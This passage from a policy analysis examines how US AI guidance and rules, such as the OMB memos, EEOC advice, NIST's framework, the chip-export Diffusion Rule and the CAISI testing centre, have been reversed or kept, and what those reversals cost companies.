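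The budget office kept much of its 2024 memos. Agencies still have to test AI systems that could seriously affect people's rights or safety before using them. The office merged its "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" categories into one, "high-impact", and dropped the duties to look for algorithmic discrimination and to let people opt out where practicable. Officials could rewrite the memos but not simply delete them, because laws Congress passed in 2020 and 2022 required the office to issue guidance on AI and agencies to list their uses of it.

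The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the laws against job discrimination, deleted its advice, which had applied an old rule of thumb to hiring software. If a tool passes 60 per cent of white applicants and 30 per cent of Black applicants, the second rate is half the first, well below the four-fifths that usually counts as acceptable. The EEOC had also told employers they could be liable for a tool they bought. The statute hasn't changed, so rejected applicants can still sue. In May 2025, four months after the EEOC deleted its advice, a federal judge in California let older applicants in *Mobley v. Workday* pursue a nationwide claim over screening software.

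Even a small procedural step can slow a reversal. The EEOC had issued the AI advice without a vote of its commissioners, so the acting chair, Andrea Lucas, didn't need a vote to remove it. Lucas also opposed the commission's 2024 guidance on workplace harassment, but the commissioners had adopted that by vote, and for most of 2025 the EEOC had too few members to vote again. The harassment guidance stayed in place until January 2026.

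NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) has lasted longest. More than a year after the White House ordered the removal of its references to diversity, misinformation and climate change, NIST still had the original text online, with a notice that a revision was in progress. The posted summary still describes responsible AI as "equitable and accountable". Deleting a few words shouldn't take a year, so NIST may be planning a larger revision, or the White House may not be pressing for the change.

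### The Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, a week before leaving office. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes three tiers of countries, with the most access for the first and heavy restrictions on the third. The rule also put a new control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it.

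Two days before that deadline, Commerce said in a press release that it wouldn't enforce the rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) notes that the department published two versions of the release, one saying it had "announced" a rescission and the other that it had "initiated" one. Either way, the rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. In March 2026, Commerce withdrew a draft global rule on chip exports without replacing it, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *US Commerce Department Withdraws AI Chip Export Rule* (2026). Commerce formally repealed the original rule in November, 18 months after the press release, according to Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026).

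The policy didn't survive, even though the rule was binding, because Commerce never enforced its main requirements. But the rule's binding form made its text hard to remove. The regulations still contained a control on the weights of advanced closed models when Commerce took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026, though Commerce did so with a letter under other authority.

The Diffusion Rule is an imperfect test of how long binding rules last, because Congress exempted export controls from notice and comment and from most court review. Commerce issued the rule before asking for comments, and nobody could easily sue when the department stopped enforcing it. Commerce can also change a binding chip policy quickly by issuing a new rule. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption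 of denial for certain chips going to China with case-by-case review, and the bureau did not publish a proposed version first.

A car safety case from the 1980s is a better comparison. In 1981 the Reagan administration scrapped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, also before manufacturers had to comply. Insurers sued, and in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) the Supreme Court held that the road safety agency hadn't properly explained its decision, partly because it had never considered requiring airbags alone. The agency had to reconsider and later adopted a new requirement. The insurers' right to sue did much to preserve the policy, and nobody had an equivalent right to sue over the Diffusion Rule.

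Political agreement seems to matter at least as much as legal form. The binding chip controls of 2022 and 2023 outlasted the Biden administration because its successor also wanted to restrict China's access. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which is voluntary for most companies, has survived three changes of president.

Guidance can also last by becoming a rule. The November 2026 rule covers some of the same ground as the export bureau's May 2025 statement on AI chips, but it is binding. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a new licence requirement for chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China and other embargoed countries, whatever they use it for.

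### The law of reversal

An agency can change an interpretation with very little procedure. In 2006 the Labor Department said that typical mortgage loan officers weren't entitled to overtime pay, and in 2010 it said that they were. A trade association argued that an agency with a settled interpretation must go through notice and comment before reversing it. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), because the department hadn't needed notice and comment to adopt the original interpretation.

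If a court can review the change, the agency must acknowledge that it is changing course and give good reasons, but it doesn't have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one. It owes a fuller explanation if the new policy contradicts its earlier findings of fact, or if people have serious reliance interests, meaning they have staked a lot on the existing policy. The Supreme Court set out these rules in *FCC v. Fox* (2009), where it upheld, by five votes to four, the broadcasting regulator's decision to start treating isolated swear words on live television as violations.

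An informal memo can become harder to revoke once people have relied on it. In 2012 the Secretary of Homeland Security announced by memo that the government would generally not deport certain people who had come to the United States illegally as children. About 700,000 were enrolled when the Trump administration tried to end the programme in 2017. The government argued that they had no right to rely on a memo that expressly conferred no rights. In *DHS v. Regents* (2020), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that officials had to consider what people had done because of the memo, such as enrolling in degrees, starting businesses and buying homes. The government could have tried again with a better explanation, but the programme outlasted the administration.

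Courts give companies less help when the guidance was vague. Makers of flavoured e-cigarettes complained that FDA guidance had suggested they might not need certain evidence, and that the agency then rejected their products for lacking it. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025) that the agency hadn't unfairly changed its position, largely because it had never committed to a particular kind of study.

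These protections would do little for frontier developers, who can seldom get a court to review AI guidance or an export order. A developer that spent millions on tests NIST recommended would probably have no legal complaint if NIST recommended different ones a year later.

A rule that Congress cancels under the Congressional Review Act is harder to revive than one an agency withdraws, because only a new law can lift the Act's ban on similar rules. An agency must send a new rule to both chambers and to GAO before it takes effect. Congress then has a limited period to cancel the rule by a simple majority in each chamber, subject to the president's veto. Congress had overturned only 20 rules this way by the end of 2022, 16 of them in 2017 and 2018, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Restoring Good Guidance Practices*.

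The Act also covers a lot of guidance. In 2018 Congress cancelled a five-year-old bulletin from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau on how discrimination law applied to car loans. Agencies often don't think to submit guidance, so the period for a vote may not start until somebody asks GAO whether the document is a rule. Congress can therefore cancel an old bulletin long after it has lost the chance to cancel a regulation of the same age.

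GAO decided in May 2026 that Commerce's press release on the Diffusion Rule was itself a rule of this kind. Commerce had argued that the release wasn't final, citing the court decision about the Federal Trade Commission's staff letter. GAO replied that whether a company can sue doesn't affect whether Congress can review. It contrasted the release with a NIST draft that was still open for public comment, which it had found in 2024 was not a rule. The final version of NIST's uplift guidance could be harder to classify, since GAO has treated Federal Reserve letters as rules because they influenced how banks operated.

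In theory, Congress could have voted to cancel the press release and so required Commerce to enforce the Diffusion Rule, but the president would almost certainly have vetoed that. The Act is most useful to a new president whose party also controls Congress and who wants to overturn the last administration's policies.

### Orders about guidance itself

Presidents have also reversed one another on how agencies may issue guidance. In October 2019, President Trump ordered agencies to put their guidance in searchable online databases and to write regulations on how they would issue it, including public comment on significant documents. Any guidance left out of the databases would count as withdrawn. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which supported the order, counts 32 departments and agencies that wrote such regulations. President Biden revoked the order on his first day in office, in January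 2021, and told agencies to undo the regulations, so even binding limits on guidance lasted little more than a year.

In January 2025 Trump revoked the order Biden had used to cancel the 2019 order, but this didn't by itself bring the 2019 order back. That month he also told agencies to identify at least ten regulations for repeal whenever they issued a new one, and he defined "regulation" broadly enough to include guidance. In February the Attorney General restored a ban on Justice Department guidance that tries to create new obligations.

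The administration has been much less strict about guidance on frontier AI. Under the 2019 order, officials would have had to post the August 2026 review framework or treat it as withdrawn, unless they could show that an exception for military or foreign affairs applied, which they might well have done given the framework's purpose. The president wanted to limit informal pressure on companies in general but has used it heavily on AI developers.

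### The testing centre under three names

CAISI has survived a change of president and two changes of name. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute in the weeks around Executive Order 14110. No statute established it, so Commerce could have closed it when Trump revoked the order. Axios reported in May 2025 that officials were instead considering renaming it the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, with largely the same responsibilities (*AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*).

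The name they chose in June, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropped the word "safety". In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained about "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. He then gave the centre much of its old work, including voluntary guidelines, testing agreements with developers, and evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks. FedScoop wrote that its main role looked "more or less the same". Lutnick also asked it to look for backdoors in adversaries' AI systems, oppose burdensome foreign regulation, and work regularly with the export bureau. Its work with the bureau became important a year later, in the dispute over Anthropic's models.

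The second renaming, in autumn 2026, changed the center's written tasks even less. The page for NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the 2025 tasks almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

The bigger changes in 2026 were to the centre's leadership and independence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in April the White House removed the new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In May, Commerce took down a web page about the testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head.

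In June, CAISI was told to stop publishing assessments. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report, described this as a pause while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409. CAISI was still not publishing its research in November, according to an Associated Press investigation carried in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). At least one assessment seems to have been exempt, since CAISI's page lists one of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June. The pause may have been aimed mainly at American models.

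The centre has also moved closer to the White House. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move there and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier. The Associated Press then reported, citing two former officials, that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Less than two weeks later, the Pentagon's chief information officer replaced Cairncross (DiMolfetta, *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup*, 2026).

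Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Other people thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. Its regular budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer found that the centre tested Anthropic's models days before the June letter, but that the results had little influence on the decision.

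Both views could be right, because a centre with better access to the president may also find it harder to publish something the president dislikes. No public evidence shows that anyone has changed a finding, but outsiders could not tell while the assessments stay private. The centre's technical work has held up better, and the centre released the uplift draft in late November while it had no permanent director.

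A statute would make the centre harder to close or redirect. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June, would write the centre's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. A president could still choose a compliant director, but only Congress could abolish the centre or take away its main tasks.

### What reversals cost companies

Commerce's reversal of the Diffusion Rule was only half finished in June 2025. The department had stopped enforcing the rule a month earlier, but Felice Laird, a consultant and former Commerce official, said she would still advise clients to follow the published text. She pointed out that the department was promising tougher penalties and considering a longer period in which to bring cases. "Either fix it or don't," she said, according to Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is ‘Incredibly Unclear,’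 Industry Officials Say* (2025).

A client who took that advice paid to comply with a rule that the government had abandoned, while one who ignored the rule had only a press release as protection. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association, officials had also told some companies that they could still use new exemptions created by the rule, and some of the association's members weren't sure whether the older chip controls still applied. A year later, in May 2026, Commerce had to clear up part of the confusion by reminding exporters that they still needed a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies outside China, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

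Large companies can cope with this more easily because they have trade lawyers and compliance staff. Laird said smaller businesses were struggling with hundreds of pages of chip controls. A company that delays a data centre until the rules are clear may also lose customers to one that takes the risk.

Companies sometimes keep a practice after the government withdraws the guidance that prompted it. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, continued to let the centre test their models after Trump revoked Executive Order 14110.

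One reason to keep a practice is that rebuilding it later may cost more than maintaining it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer's testing team costs $6 million to set up and $1 million a year to run. If officials withdraw the guidance and it cannot return for four years, closing the team saves $4 million, but the developer would have to spend another $6 million if the guidance returned. On cost alone, it should keep the team if it thinks the chance of a return is above 4/6, or about 67 per cent. If a state law still required half the team's work, closing the other half would save $2 million. If rebuilding that half would still cost nearly $6 million, the threshold would fall to about 33 per cent.

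Practices that are expensive to set up but cheap to run are likely to outlast the guidance that prompted them. Developers would be much quicker to drop an expensive test that they have to repeat for every new model. Repeated reversals in guidance may also make companies slower to invest, since they have reason to wait and see whether a recommendation lasts.

### Reversal as correction

Defenders of guidance can reply that easy reversal is one of its main advantages. Commerce called the Diffusion Rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and told GAO that not enforcing it would have a significant positive effect on the market. If that was right, dropping the rule quickly spared companies a lot of pointless work, and a procedure that kept it in force for another two years would have done harm. Most of the trouble chip companies complained about came from Commerce leaving the old text in place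 for 18 months. Withdrawing a recommendation avoids this problem because it leaves no binding text in place.

The case for guidance that is easy to revise is strongest when the agency has learned something. If CAISI finds that its uplift test misses a danger, it can post a better version that week, and developers should welcome it. But many of the reversals in 2025 happened because voters had chosen a president with different priorities. For that reason, the EEOC took down its advice on hiring software and the White House asked NIST to remove references to climate change. Neither was responding to new evidence that the four-fifths comparison was misleading or that the climate references had made AI less safe. An election is a legitimate reason to change a policy, but it doesn't make the new version more accurate.

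Companies and outside researchers can tell a correction from a change in political preference only if the agency explains what it found. NIST could easily do this for its testing advice by publishing its reasons with each revision and keeping the old version online. CAISI would find this harder while it isn't publishing its assessments, since those would often be the evidence for the change.
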